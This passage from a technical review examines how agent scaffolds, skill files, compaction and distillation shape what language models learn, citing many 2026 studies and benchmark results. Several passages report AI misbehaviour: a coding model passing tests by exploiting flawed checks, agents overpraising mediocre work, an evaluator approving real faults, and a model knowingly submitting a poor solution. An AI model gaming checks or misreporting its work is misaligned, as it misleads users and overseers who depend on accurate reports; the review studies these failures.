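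Distillation did not transfer specific procedures nearly as well. Men and colleagues trained a student separately with two alchemy teachers that both had perfect scores. One used the recipes the student knew, and the other made the same products from different ingredients. On middle-length tasks, the student's average success rate rose from 12.97% to 42.19% with the first teacher and fell to 6.09% with the second. With the second teacher, the training objective penalised valid steps that the teacher would not have taken, and it weakened the student's old recipes without fully establishing new ones. Distilling from a teacher that works differently from the student could do similar damage.

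### Rewarding the outcome of a long run

For reinforcement learning, a developer needs only tasks and a way to check the results, such as a set of tests. Training maximises the expected reward

*J*(θ) = E_{τ∼π_θ} [*R*(τ)]

where *R*(τ) is, in the simplest case, 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

∇*J*(θ) = E_{τ∼π_θ} [ *R*(τ) Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) ]

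A successful run therefore makes every action in it more likely. Nothing in the formula identifies which actions brought about the success.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) makes this signal steadier by comparing several runs at the same task. It replaces each run's reward with an advantage: the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight runs succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every token in the successful runs gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token in the failed ones −0.58. If one of the successful runs in the invoice job edited an unrelated file and later restored it, training will reinforce that detour as strongly as the correct fix. Such errors tend to cancel out over many runs, but longer runs contain more irrelevant actions that are reinforced along with the useful ones. If all eight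 runs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Some developers train a second network, a critic, to estimate the chance of success from each point in a run. If the estimate rises from 40% to 70% after an edit, that edit gets more credit than the steps around it. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train coding agents and beat a GRPO-style alternative by 4.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. But the critic learns from the same final rewards, so it can misjudge a step too.

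Tool outputs take up much of a long run, but they do not belong in the loss. The probability of a run is a product of two kinds of terms:

*P*(τ) = Πₜ *P*(*o*ₜ | *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁) · π_θ(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ)

The first term is the probability that the environment returns a given observation, and the second is the probability that the model takes a given action. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum in which only the second kind of term contains θ. The other terms have zero gradient, so the model isn't trained to predict the tool outputs, though it still reads them and learns to respond to them. If a developer included them in the loss by mistake, training would make the model more likely to generate the tool outputs seen in successful runs. It might then learn to write that all the tests had passed instead of running them.

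Men and colleagues compared GRPO with on-policy distillation on student models that had learned from a mixture of good and bad planning. The table gives average success across short, medium-length and long tasks.

| Bad patterns in earlier training | Length of tasks in later training | Before | After GRPO | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Short | 26.1% | 36.2% | 42.7% |
| Half | Long | 26.1% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
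| Two-thirds | Short | 15.2% | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Two-thirds | Long | 15.2% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

GRPO failed when the student was weak and the practice tasks were long. That student had solved no long tasks even with eight attempts at each, so most of its groups probably contained no success to learn from. Distillation still worked because the teacher gave feedback on every token. But distillation used a perfect teacher, which frontier developers do not have. It also made the student's attempts more alike. When half the patterns were bad and the practice tasks were long, the student solved 54.7% of tasks at least once in eight attempts after GRPO, against 46.4% after distillation. Men and colleagues interpret GRPO's successes as selection among patterns the model had already seen in earlier training. If that holds outside their artificial world, reinforcement learning can make a good habit reliable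 only if the model already shows it occasionally.

A model can also earn the reward through a flaw in the check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did this in some test runs. METR counted those runs as failures, which gave the model a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. This means the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled human that long. Counting the cheating runs as successes would have raised the time horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR's test does not show where the model acquired this behaviour, but an outcome reward would reinforce it whenever the check failed to catch it.

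### Withdrawing skill files

A skill file can help a model find its first successes, but a model that always has the file may never learn to work without it. In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore withdrew the files during reinforcement learning. For ALFWorld, a household text game, they started with six skill files, then cut the limit to three in the second stage and zero in the last. Every ten training steps, they tested the model with and without each file on matching tasks and kept only the files that still helped. They trained two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

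Without any skill files at test time, the smaller model completed 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks. A comparable model trained without skill files, which also received its history as compressed images, completed 78.2%. In WebShop, the simulated shop, the figures were 66.4% and 56.3%. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the model trained with skill files averaged 40.8%, compared with 34.2% for the other model, but almost all of the gain came from Bamboogle, where it scored 63.7% compared with 24.0%. On the other six, the two models were within about three points of each other.

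The best evidence that withdrawal mattered comes from models that kept all their skill files throughout training. When Lu and colleagues removed the files, these models lost 12.3 to 13.3 percentage points on ALFWorld, whereas the model trained with gradual withdrawal gained 1.6. But gradual withdrawal alone did not make the model independent of the files. When the researchers chose which files to keep at random, instead of by how much they helped, success fell by 13.7 points on removal.

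Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) argue in *SKILLC* that withdrawal alone leaves a gap in the training signal. At any point in training, all runs at a task have the same help, so the model gets the same credit for a success whether or not it needed the file. Their method runs each task both with and without the file. Suppose all four assisted runs succeed and only one of four unassisted runs does. Comparing all eight together gives each success an advantage of +0.77. Comparing each group separately gives the unassisted success an advantage of +1.73 and the assisted runs zero, because they all did equally well. The method combines both comparisons and adds a further correction that favours unassisted success while the file still helps.

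In their tests, the method reached 90.6% on ALFWorld without skill files, against 85.9% for the method of Lu and colleagues. But GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that used no skill files at all, reached 90.8% on ALFWorld, though it was slightly behind on WebShop, at 72.8% against 74.0%. At least for these tasks, a model can apparently discover the procedures through practice, and a written skill is one of several aids to learning. Neither study tested the trained models in a new kind of environment with different tools, so both give stronger evidence that the models can work without the skill file than that they learned a skill they can use elsewhere.

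### Continuing across compactions

Unlike a skill file, which comes from outside, a compaction summary can be written by the model itself, which has to select the information it will need later. In *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), OpenAI described the model as its first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction, and reported internal runs lasting more than 24 hours. The announcement does not describe the training method. OpenAI ran all its published evaluations with compaction on, so the scores do not show what the training added.

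In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush explain that Cursor makes its coding model, Composer, summarise its own work during reinforcement learning so that it can learn from runs much longer than its context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 have compared forms of compaction for helping a model work longer when it is in use, and that the developers of Kimi K2.5 have compared compaction with swarms of subagents that each take on part of a task. Neither comparison necessarily involves training the model to write summaries.

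Li and colleagues published a full method, which was also used in training the open model GLM-5.2. When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise the goal, the work so far, unresolved errors and likely next steps. The model then continues from the summary and its last two turns. A single final reward for solving the task applies to both the summaries and the ordinary actions. The researchers did not score the summaries separately because they could not tell in advance which details would matter.

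Compactions split a run into segments that are trained separately. If each segment ended with the final reward, a summary written early in the run would get credit as though success had followed immediately. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the advantage of each token by (γλ)^*N*, where *N* is the number of tokens the model generated in later segments. The constants γ and λ control how fast credit fades with distance, and their product is slightly below 1. Without this correction, success on SWE-bench Verified was 3.4 percentage points lower.

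The quality of summaries can make a large difference: the same coding model's success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on which model wrote them. Training GLM-4.5-Air both to write summaries and to work from them raised its score from 59.8% to 66.4% on a sample of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. When the researchers excluded the summaries from the loss, so that the model wasn't directly trained to write them, the scores were 64.5% and 21.7%. Most of the SWE-bench gain therefore came from practice at working with summaries, while the Terminal-Bench gain depended on learning to write them. The trained model also wrote longer and more detailed summaries.

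The shared reward is still a poor measure of how good any single summary is. *RECAP* (2026) argues that a run can fail for reasons unrelated to its summaries, and proposes an additional signal that directly evaluates each summary's effect. A model trained on the final reward alone could, for example, learn to put everything it has seen into its summaries because this worked on average.

### Why training can tie a model to one scaffold

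In all these methods, the model practises inside some scaffold *H*. The objective of reinforcement learning is then really

*J*_H(θ) = E_{τ∼(π_θ, *H*)} [*R*(τ)]

because the scaffold helps determine which contexts the model sees and what its actions do. Training raises success with *H*, and success with any other scaffold improves only as a side effect. If *H* always runs the tests after an edit, the model gets no extra reward for choosing to run them, and so has no reason to learn the habit. If *H* offers one particular editing tool, the model gets thousands of hours of practice with that tool's format and none with any other.

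Li and colleagues trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air with compaction and another with a long context window and no compaction, then tested both versions each way. On SWE-bench Verified, each version did better in the setting it was trained in. The version trained with compaction scored 66.4% with it and 61.8% in a long window, while the other scored 62.8% with compaction and 64.0% in a long window. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version trained with compaction was ahead in both settings, which suggests that some of what it had learned was not specific to compaction. In the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, ordinary reinforcement learning without compaction raised success within a single window from 47.3% to 52.5%, but lowered success with compaction from 50.5% to 48.2%.

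Commercial developers often want the model to fit the scaffold closely, because they sell the two together. The deeplearning.ai article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained Composer 2.5 by reinforcement learning in a simulated version of an agent's harness. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on tasks meant to make it work better in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, and recommended the model only for coding in Codex or similar environments. A developer can then adjust the scaffold to the trained model and train the next model in the adjusted scaffold. After a few rounds, the product may have improved a great deal, but its success rate does not show how much of the improvement the model would keep in a different scaffold.

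Models do not inevitably depend on the scaffold they were trained in, though. METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex and in a simple scaffold with automatic compaction, and the model seemed to do worse in both than in METR's own scaffold. Its estimated time horizon in Codex was below one hour. METR suspects that Codex is designed for somewhat different workflows, and it could not use exactly the same tasks for the comparison. Even so, if the model had learned its skills only as Codex habits, it should not have done better in METR's scaffold.

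A developer who wants portable skills can vary the scaffold during training and maximise the average of *J*_H over many versions of *H*. Habits that work with only one editor or one form of reminder then score lower on average than habits that work with all of them. Lu and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues, varied a single component by training with and without the skill file. Developers could also vary the tools, prompts and memory, but this would cost more and might make the model slightly worse in the product it was built for.

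## Is there scaffold work that a model cannot absorb?

Training in varied scaffolds may make a model less dependent on any one of them, but there might be some scaffold work that a model cannot absorb, however a developer trains it. Gai and colleagues argue that a model that can carry out every step of a scaffold's procedure may still be unable to carry out the whole procedure by itself. They support this with experiments, mostly on very small models, and with a theorem about finding paths.

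### Students that fell short of their teachers

Gai and colleagues put a base model *M* in a scaffold *A* that calls it many times and keeps a record between calls. They train a student on traces from this combination, the teacher *A*[*M*], and test the student without the scaffold. The student is the same size as *M*, so if it performs worse than the teacher, training did not transfer all of the scaffold's benefit.

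The first experiments used transformers with two layers and 0.68 million parameters. One task was to write a string of 64 brackets of four kinds, with every opening bracket matched by a closing bracket in the right order. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid. Both tasks also included unfamiliar test cases, which were strings with different proportions of the four brackets and puzzles that tended to need longer solutions.

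One scaffold made the model backtrack. After each step, a verifier estimated the model's chance of success, and the scaffold undid the step with a probability of about 1 − (new chance ÷ old chance). A move that cut the chance from 60% to 30% would be undone half the time. The other scaffold, used only for Sokoban, ran A\* search, a standard planning algorithm. A\* keeps a queue of positions and always explores the one with the lowest total of moves made and estimated moves remaining. The model only picked the two most promising moves from each position.

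On Sokoban, the A\* teacher solved 99% of familiar puzzles and 98% of unfamiliar ones, while the backtracking teacher solved 76.5% and 60.5%. On both tasks, students trained from scratch on the traces did worse than the base model did without any scaffold. Students that started from the base model did about as well as it and much worse than their teachers.

Gai and colleagues then tried 1,000 to 20,000 traces, 3,000 to 8,000 training steps, four trace formats, and traces from unfamiliar puzzles. They also mixed in ordinary demonstrations of the task. When these made up 30% of the data, they repaired most of the damage from training on traces alone, but no mixture made the student much better than the base model.

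The backtracking results have a weakness. One version of the verifier estimated the chance of success by letting the model complete the puzzle and counting successes. It used one completion per estimate when producing traces but 1,000 for evaluation, so the student seems to have learned from a much noisier teacher than the one it had to match. The students also fell short in the A\* experiments, which do not have this problem.

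### What narrowed the gap

Larger students did better. In Sokoban, the largest students trained on backtracking traces outperformed their teacher on both familiar and unfamiliar puzzles. With A\*, the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as student size increased, but no student closed it.

A simpler scaffold was also easier to absorb. In the bracket task, Gai and colleagues replaced the probabilistic backtracking with a fixed rule. When a verifier flagged the latest bracket as wrong, the scaffold deleted the last four and the model wrote them again. The student learned to write the backtrack marker itself. On familiar strings it reached about 97%, which they count as matching the teacher. The base model already scored 94.7%, however, so there was little to gain. On unfamiliar strings the best student reached 68.0%, against 65.0% for the base model and 87.3% for a teacher with a perfect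 verifier.

Outside code still deleted the brackets whenever the student wrote the marker, so the student had taken over only the decision to backtrack. A student trained on traces of familiar strings got 54.3% of unfamiliar strings right with the deletions, but only 13.3% when it had to write straight through.

A longer chain of thought, meaning more written steps before the answer, also helped. In a third task, models simplified arithmetic expressions with 20 operators, one operation per step, keeping only remainders after division by 11. Gai and colleagues trained each model to write only the first *L* steps and then the answer. The scaffold sampled 16 candidates for each next step and checked them against the known solution. Without the scaffold, accuracy was poor for short chains but jumped between 18 and 19 steps, matching the accuracy with the scaffold. At that length, the model was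 writing out nearly the whole solution. This experiment also compared the same model with and without its scaffold, and did not train a student on traces.

The same pattern appeared in a pretrained language model. Gai and colleagues put Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, in a branching scaffold for competition mathematics. The model attempts a problem several times, merges each group of attempts into a new solution, and repeats the merging until one solution remains. With groups of four and three rounds of merging, this takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls.

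The model solved about 31% of the test problems alone and 43.6% with 85 calls. The student, which wrote out all the attempts and merges as one long text, levelled off near 36%. It recovered most of the benefit of small trees, but larger trees kept improving only the teacher. Giving the student more trainable weights without enlarging the underlying model added only 2.2 points, while a student built on the 4-billion-parameter version surpassed the teacher.

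That last result is hard to interpret because the larger model was presumably better at mathematics even before training on the traces. It could beat a smaller model's scaffolded score without having absorbed the scaffold's procedure. Running the larger model in the same scaffold and measuring how much its score still improves would test this.

### Finding a path

The theorem concerns directed graphs, which consist of points (vertices) and one-way links between them (edges). Suppose a graph has six vertices, connected by the edges *s*→*a*, *s*→*b*, *a*→*c*, *c*→*a*, *b*→*d* and *d*→*t*. The problem is to decide whether any path leads from *s* to *t*. The vertices can represent states in a piece of reasoning, and the edges can represent valid steps.

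To check whether the edge *a*→*c* exists, the model only has to look up one entry in a table with six rows and six columns. The scaffold uses the model for lookups of this kind and does everything else itself. From *s* it finds *a* and *b*, and from those it finds *c* and *d*. Vertex *c* leads only back to *a*, which the scaffold has already visited, but *d* leads to *t*, so *t* is reachable from *s*. Deleting just the edge *d*→*t* makes *t* unreachable, but the scaffold can establish this only after it runs out of new vertices. For *N* vertices, the search needs at most *N*² lookups, here 36, and three lists with one bit per vertex.

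The student has to decide from the whole table at once. What it can compute depends on its circuit-like structure. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines a circuit as a loop-free network of gates, including majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. A transformer similarly processes all positions of a text in parallel, with the same number of layers for any length of text. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, every problem a transformer can decide in a single pass is in TC⁰.

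NL is the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. To look for a path to *t*, the machine stores only its current vertex and the number of steps taken, and guesses which edge to follow next. The answer is yes if some series of guesses reaches *t*. Storing the current vertex takes only about 20 bits, even in a graph with a million vertices.

Path-finding is among the hardest problems in NL, because very simple circuits can translate every other problem in the class into it. So if a fixed-depth student could decide path-finding for every graph, all of NL would lie inside TC⁰. The theorem assumes that it does not, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

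Letting the student write a short chain of thought does not change the result. If the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the number of possible chains grows only as a power of the input's length. A circuit with two extra layers can check all of them in parallel to see whether the one the model would write ends in "yes". With two possible tokens, there are 1,024 chains of ten tokens, which is few enough to check, but about 10³⁰¹ chains of 1,000 tokens, which is too many for the argument to work.

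### How far the theorem reaches

This worst-case result implies that such a student must fail on some graphs, but these might be rare or enormous, and the student could be right about nearly every graph it is given. Extra layers also help a lot. A model that has worked out which vertices are two steps apart can join those paths to find vertices four steps apart, then eight, and ten doublings cover paths of 1,024 edges. Gai and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can solve the problem if its depth grows with the input.

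The restriction to short chains matters even more in practice, since current models may write many thousands of tokens before answering. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it writes. The table combines its results with the later result on short chains, for an idealised transformer and an input of length *n*.

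| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None, or about log *n* | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Also anything a finite-state machine can decide by reading the input once with a fixed set of internal states |
| About *n*² | Also whether a path exists in a directed graph |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of *n* |

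A fixed-depth model that can write enough tokens can carry out the search that the theorem otherwise rules out. But the guarantee allows for a very large number of tokens. The table for a graph with 1,000 vertices has a million entries, so *n* is a million and *n*² is a trillion. A well-organised written search might need far fewer tokens, though Merrill and Sabharwal expect running a large transformer for polynomially many steps to be impractical.

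No fixed budget of chain-of-thought steps is enough for every problem, either. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that for any reasonable budget of at least *n* steps, a slightly larger one lets transformers solve additional problems. For instance, some problem is solvable with about *n*²·¹ steps but not with *n*². So a model limited to any such budget cannot reproduce every scaffold procedure. However, the proof does not identify a practical problem that requires the larger budget.

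The theorem covers only students with short chains, so it does not explain why the A\* students in Sokoban failed. Those students wrote out the entire search, including its dead ends, before giving a plan. Gai and colleagues attribute the failure to limited capacity, partly because earlier work has shown that supervised training is an optimal way to distil a teacher when capacity is not the constraint. They acknowledge relying on this assumption. The students might instead have been large enough to do the search but unable to learn it from the traces.

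### A solution can exist and still be hard to learn

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, show that this can happen. They trained transformers to simulate simple counters and give the final state after 15 to 25 inputs. A counter modulo 7, for example, starts at 0 and adds each input, going back to 0 when it reaches 7, so the inputs 5, 4 and 6 take it through the states 5, 2 and 1.

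Models trained only on inputs and final states failed, while models that learned to write out every intermediate state succeeded. Tsilivis and colleagues then removed the written states from the training data one at a time, starting with the earliest, and many of the models learned to give the final state immediately. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) had introduced this method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* and used it to teach the small model GPT-2 to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any working.

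Even transformers with a single layer could absorb the counters. For a given number of parameters, wider models did better than deeper ones, which suggests that the models had learned a shortcut that handles many inputs in parallel, rather than simply moving the written steps into successive layers.

Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity by first writing out the intermediate steps and then dropping them one by one during training. Parity is the problem of deciding whether an unknown set of positions in the input contains an odd number of ones, and researchers have good reason to think it is very hard to learn directly from examples. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to transformers with several layers, where 16 unknown positions require four layers and four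 stages of training.

Parity is in TC⁰, since majority gates can be used to count, so these proofs are compatible with the theorem about paths. But they make a student's failure weaker evidence that it lacks capacity. Gai and colleagues varied the amount and mixture of data but did not remove the trace gradually, and some of their same-sized students might have done better with gradual removal.

Absorbing the steps made the models less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues tested them on sequences whose totals were skewed compared with those in training, and accuracy fell as the models wrote out fewer steps. By the working definition, the models had internalised the skill only in part, because it did not transfer to the new setting. Training on a mixture of long and short chains from the start produced a model that could either answer at once or write out its steps, and it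 handled unfamiliar inputs better when it wrote them out.

### When the record does not fit

A model can use a long chain of thought only if the chain fits in its context window. Gai and colleagues examined this limit with QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model built to prove olympiad theorems. Its developers had reported that a scaffold with repeated merging raised the model's score on a proof benchmark from 40.0% to 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens. One run of that scaffold uses about 1.5 million tokens, so Gai's team tried smaller branching trees on 300 problems.

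Trees with five to seven calls were not clearly better than a single attempt. A tree with 40 calls was clearly better, but its trace was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the 262,000-token window considered for training. The experiment did not include training a student, and each problem was run only once. The trace length is also an obstacle only when training a student to copy the full transcript. A developer could train on summaries instead, as in the methods for continuing across compactions.

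Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that summarising is as powerful as any method that keeps all of a model's work in one running text with a bounded window, but that letting the model call itself is more powerful. In a recursive call, the model passes a subtask to a fresh context and receives only the answer, while the scaffold stores the paused context elsewhere. For a computation of a million steps, each context needs to hold only the input and some multiple of 20 extra tokens. In the worst case, though, the number of paused contexts can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

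In *Recursive Agent Optimization (2026)*, trained agents that could delegate in this way completed 95% of a set of crafting tasks, including 88% of the hard ones, with a context window of about 8,000 tokens. A single agent with the same limit completed 24% of the tasks and none of the hard ones. A model can learn when to delegate and what to ask for, but something outside the model has to store the paused contexts that don't fit in its window and bring them back.

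### Keeping the loop and absorbing the rest

Most questions about internalised skill concern a model in a minimal scaffold that still runs it in a loop, whereas the student in the theorem has no loop. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a specialised scaffold a model can absorb if it keeps a plain loop and a tool for running commands. The tests used Qwen3.5-9B on spreadsheet work, tasks across several apps, and a chemistry problem of finding which ingredients would produce a given molecule.

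Before training, the model averaged 23.3% in the minimal scaffold and 41.7% with scaffolds optimised for each domain. Ye and colleagues then trained it on runs in which a second agent, guided by the specialised scaffold, had corrected its actions as it worked. Afterwards the model reached 44.3% in the minimal scaffold, without the second agent or any specialised parts, matching its scaffolded teacher of the same size.

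In a controlled comparison of training methods, training on the corrected runs led to a 30% success rate, while the alternatives led to rates of 3% to 15%. One alternative was training on traces recorded inside the specialised scaffold, which is close to what Gai and colleagues did.

The model may also have learned about spreadsheets and chemistry from its training tasks, which the scaffolded version it overtook was not trained on. Ye and colleagues drew on scaffolds made of tools, rules, advice and stored experience, which are easier for a model to internalise than a search through thousands of positions. A model that has learned to check a spreadsheet before declaring it finished can do so in one extra turn of the loop, but searching a large graph would still take many turns and require somewhere to record the vertices it had visited.

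## How much do current models still depend on their scaffolds?

Ye and colleagues trained a small model to work without its specialised scaffold. Most of the evidence on the much larger models in commercial use comes from developers who removed parts of a scaffold and researchers who ran the same model in several scaffolds. The effects they measured range from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points.

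### Taking parts away

In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described how, as new Claude models came out, he had simplified a scaffold for building whole applications. The scaffold used three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator wrote the software in "sprints", one feature at a time. An evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would and failed any sprint that fell below a set standard. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on the criteria for completing it, with 27 for one sprint.

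An earlier version had also reset the context window between sessions to counter Claude Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety, a habit of finishing early. Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost this habit, so the engineer dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" on that model. With Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints as well, and the generator still worked coherently for more than two hours on a browser-based music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

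The planner and the evaluator still helped. Without the planner, the generator started coding straight from the short request and built an application with fewer features. In the music program, the evaluator found a record button that switched on and off but captured no sound, and clips the user could not drag along the timeline.

The engineer used a separate evaluator because Claude agents tended to praise their own work confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A separate copy of the model was lenient too. In early runs, it found real faults, reasoned that they did not matter, and approved the work. But the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator self-critical. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was useful for work at the edge of the generator's ability, but unnecessary for work the generator did reliably alone.

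These are one engineer's observations on a few builds, not a controlled trial. In the most direct comparison, Opus 4.5 built a video game maker once alone and once in the full scaffold. The game from the solo run did not respond to the controls, while the one from the scaffolded run was playable. But the scaffolded run cost over 20 times as much, and nobody gave the solo agent the same budget to find its mistake. The engineer also removed the sprints at the same time as switching to a new model and changing when the evaluator checked the work. In an earlier attempt, the engineer cut many parts at once but could not match the original results or tell which parts mattered.

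*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test in the opposite direction, starting from mini-SWE-agent, a plain loop with a command line, and adding components one at a time. The 200 tasks came from ProgramBench, where a model must recreate a program from scratch after trying out a working copy. The table shows how many percentage points each addition raised or lowered the score.

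| Addition to the plain loop | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents with jobs specific to the task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

A to-do list with reminders, like Claude Code's old TodoWrite tool, brought only small gains. This fits Anthropic's claim that newer models keep track of their work without one. The most useful subagents studied the original program's behaviour, compared the new version with it and reviewed the result before submission. More generic subagents, for jobs such as "requirement analysis", made the results worse.

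Hu and colleagues read the failed runs and found that agents in the plain loop often misjudged how much to explore. When recreating the calendar program calcurse, the agent tried the original only three times before writing its own version, which passed 62% of the tests. In the full scaffold, it tried the original 45 times and passed 75%. On another program, the plain loop's agent explored too much, running 133 trials and passing 25% of the tests, compared with 43 trials and 68% in the full scaffold. As in Anthropic's builds, the models mainly lacked judgement about whether they had checked enough. However, Hu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and stopped each run after 300 steps instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000. With reasoning on and more steps, the models might have done more of this checking unprompted.

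### Commercial products against plain loops

Claude Code and Codex bundle many such components. In February 2026 METR tested whether they outperform other scaffolds on the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's own scaffold, Triframe. Before each action, Triframe prompts one copy of the model for advice, several more for possible actions, and others to rate those actions.

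To test whether the differences could be due to chance, METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons for each sample (bootstrapping). Claude Code beat the plain loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Only the Opus comparison comes close to measuring the scaffold gap. The GPT-5 result does not show that GPT-5 can do without scaffolding, because Triframe is more elaborate than Codex, which METR describes as a simple loop with a better editing tool and much longer prompts. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that GPT-5 does better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct.

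METR tested whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. The software connecting the products to METR's tests was somewhat rough, and METR thinks that extra prompting against giving up early could have helped moderately. A more basic problem is that people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex, whereas METR's agents work alone. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering further help to a user who did not exist. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's staff member suspected that it was reluctant to untick finished items.

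Codex looks stronger on public leaderboards. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex. This does not contradict METR's result, because mini-SWE-agent is a much barer scaffold than Triframe. But different teams submit the leaderboard entries, and the survey treats them as an observational comparison.

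*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark of software repairs published in October, made a larger controlled comparison. It ran three open models at their highest reasoning setting on 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and in two fuller scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode. The scaffold hardly affected accuracy for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Only one of the six comparisons between scaffolds for these two models showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds.

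The choice of scaffold made almost no difference to how well GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did on software repair. But Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in the plain loop, mini-SWE-agent, as it did in Pi (2.6 million against 1.3 million).

### Structured scaffolds for general questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger effects. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace gave five models 53 questions from its first level and 86 from the harder second level, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. The second had a planner, an actor and a rater that could send work back. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools, then carried it out in a fresh context.

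One of Starace's preregistered predictions was that more capable models would depend less on the choice of scaffold. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs that a software fault interrupted.

| Model | Gap at Level 1 (points) | Gap at Level 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
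| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap shrank from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, as predicted. On the harder ones, Opus had the largest gap, answering 56% correctly in the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

The 28 points are probably an overestimate of what the structure contributed. The software fault came from Anthropic's service and mostly affected the structured scaffolds. If the interrupted runs count as failures, Opus's gap is 14 points. Excluding those runs is reasonable, but a fault in fetching web pages is more likely in runs that fetch many pages, so the remaining runs may not be typical.

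The scaffolds also had different tools. The plain loop had a full web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and an editor. In Starace's statistical model, the planner-actor-rater scaffold raised Opus's log-odds of success by 1.20 over the plain loop, and the plan-first scaffold raised them by 1.29. These two scaffolds had the same tools and helped Opus almost equally despite their different structures, so the tools may account for a good part of the benefit. The structure did matter for Haiku, which got only 22.6% of Level 1 questions right in the plan-first scaffold, significantly fewer than in either of the others.

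Starace ran every model with reasoning switched off, although he had planned to leave it on. Without reasoning, a scaffold that makes the model write a plan supplies some of the deliberation that a reasoning model would do anyway. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* used the highest reasoning settings and found very small effects from scaffolding. The two studies' tasks were too different for this to prove that reasoning replaces scaffolding, but repeating Starace's experiment with reasoning on would be a good test.

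The plain loop was also less efficient, averaging 22 tool calls per attempt at Level 2, against 8.8 for the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 6.4 for the plan-first one. When a tool call failed, agents still reached a correct answer 38% of the time in the plain loop, 57% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 51% in the plan-first one, though Starace does not claim to know why.

### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

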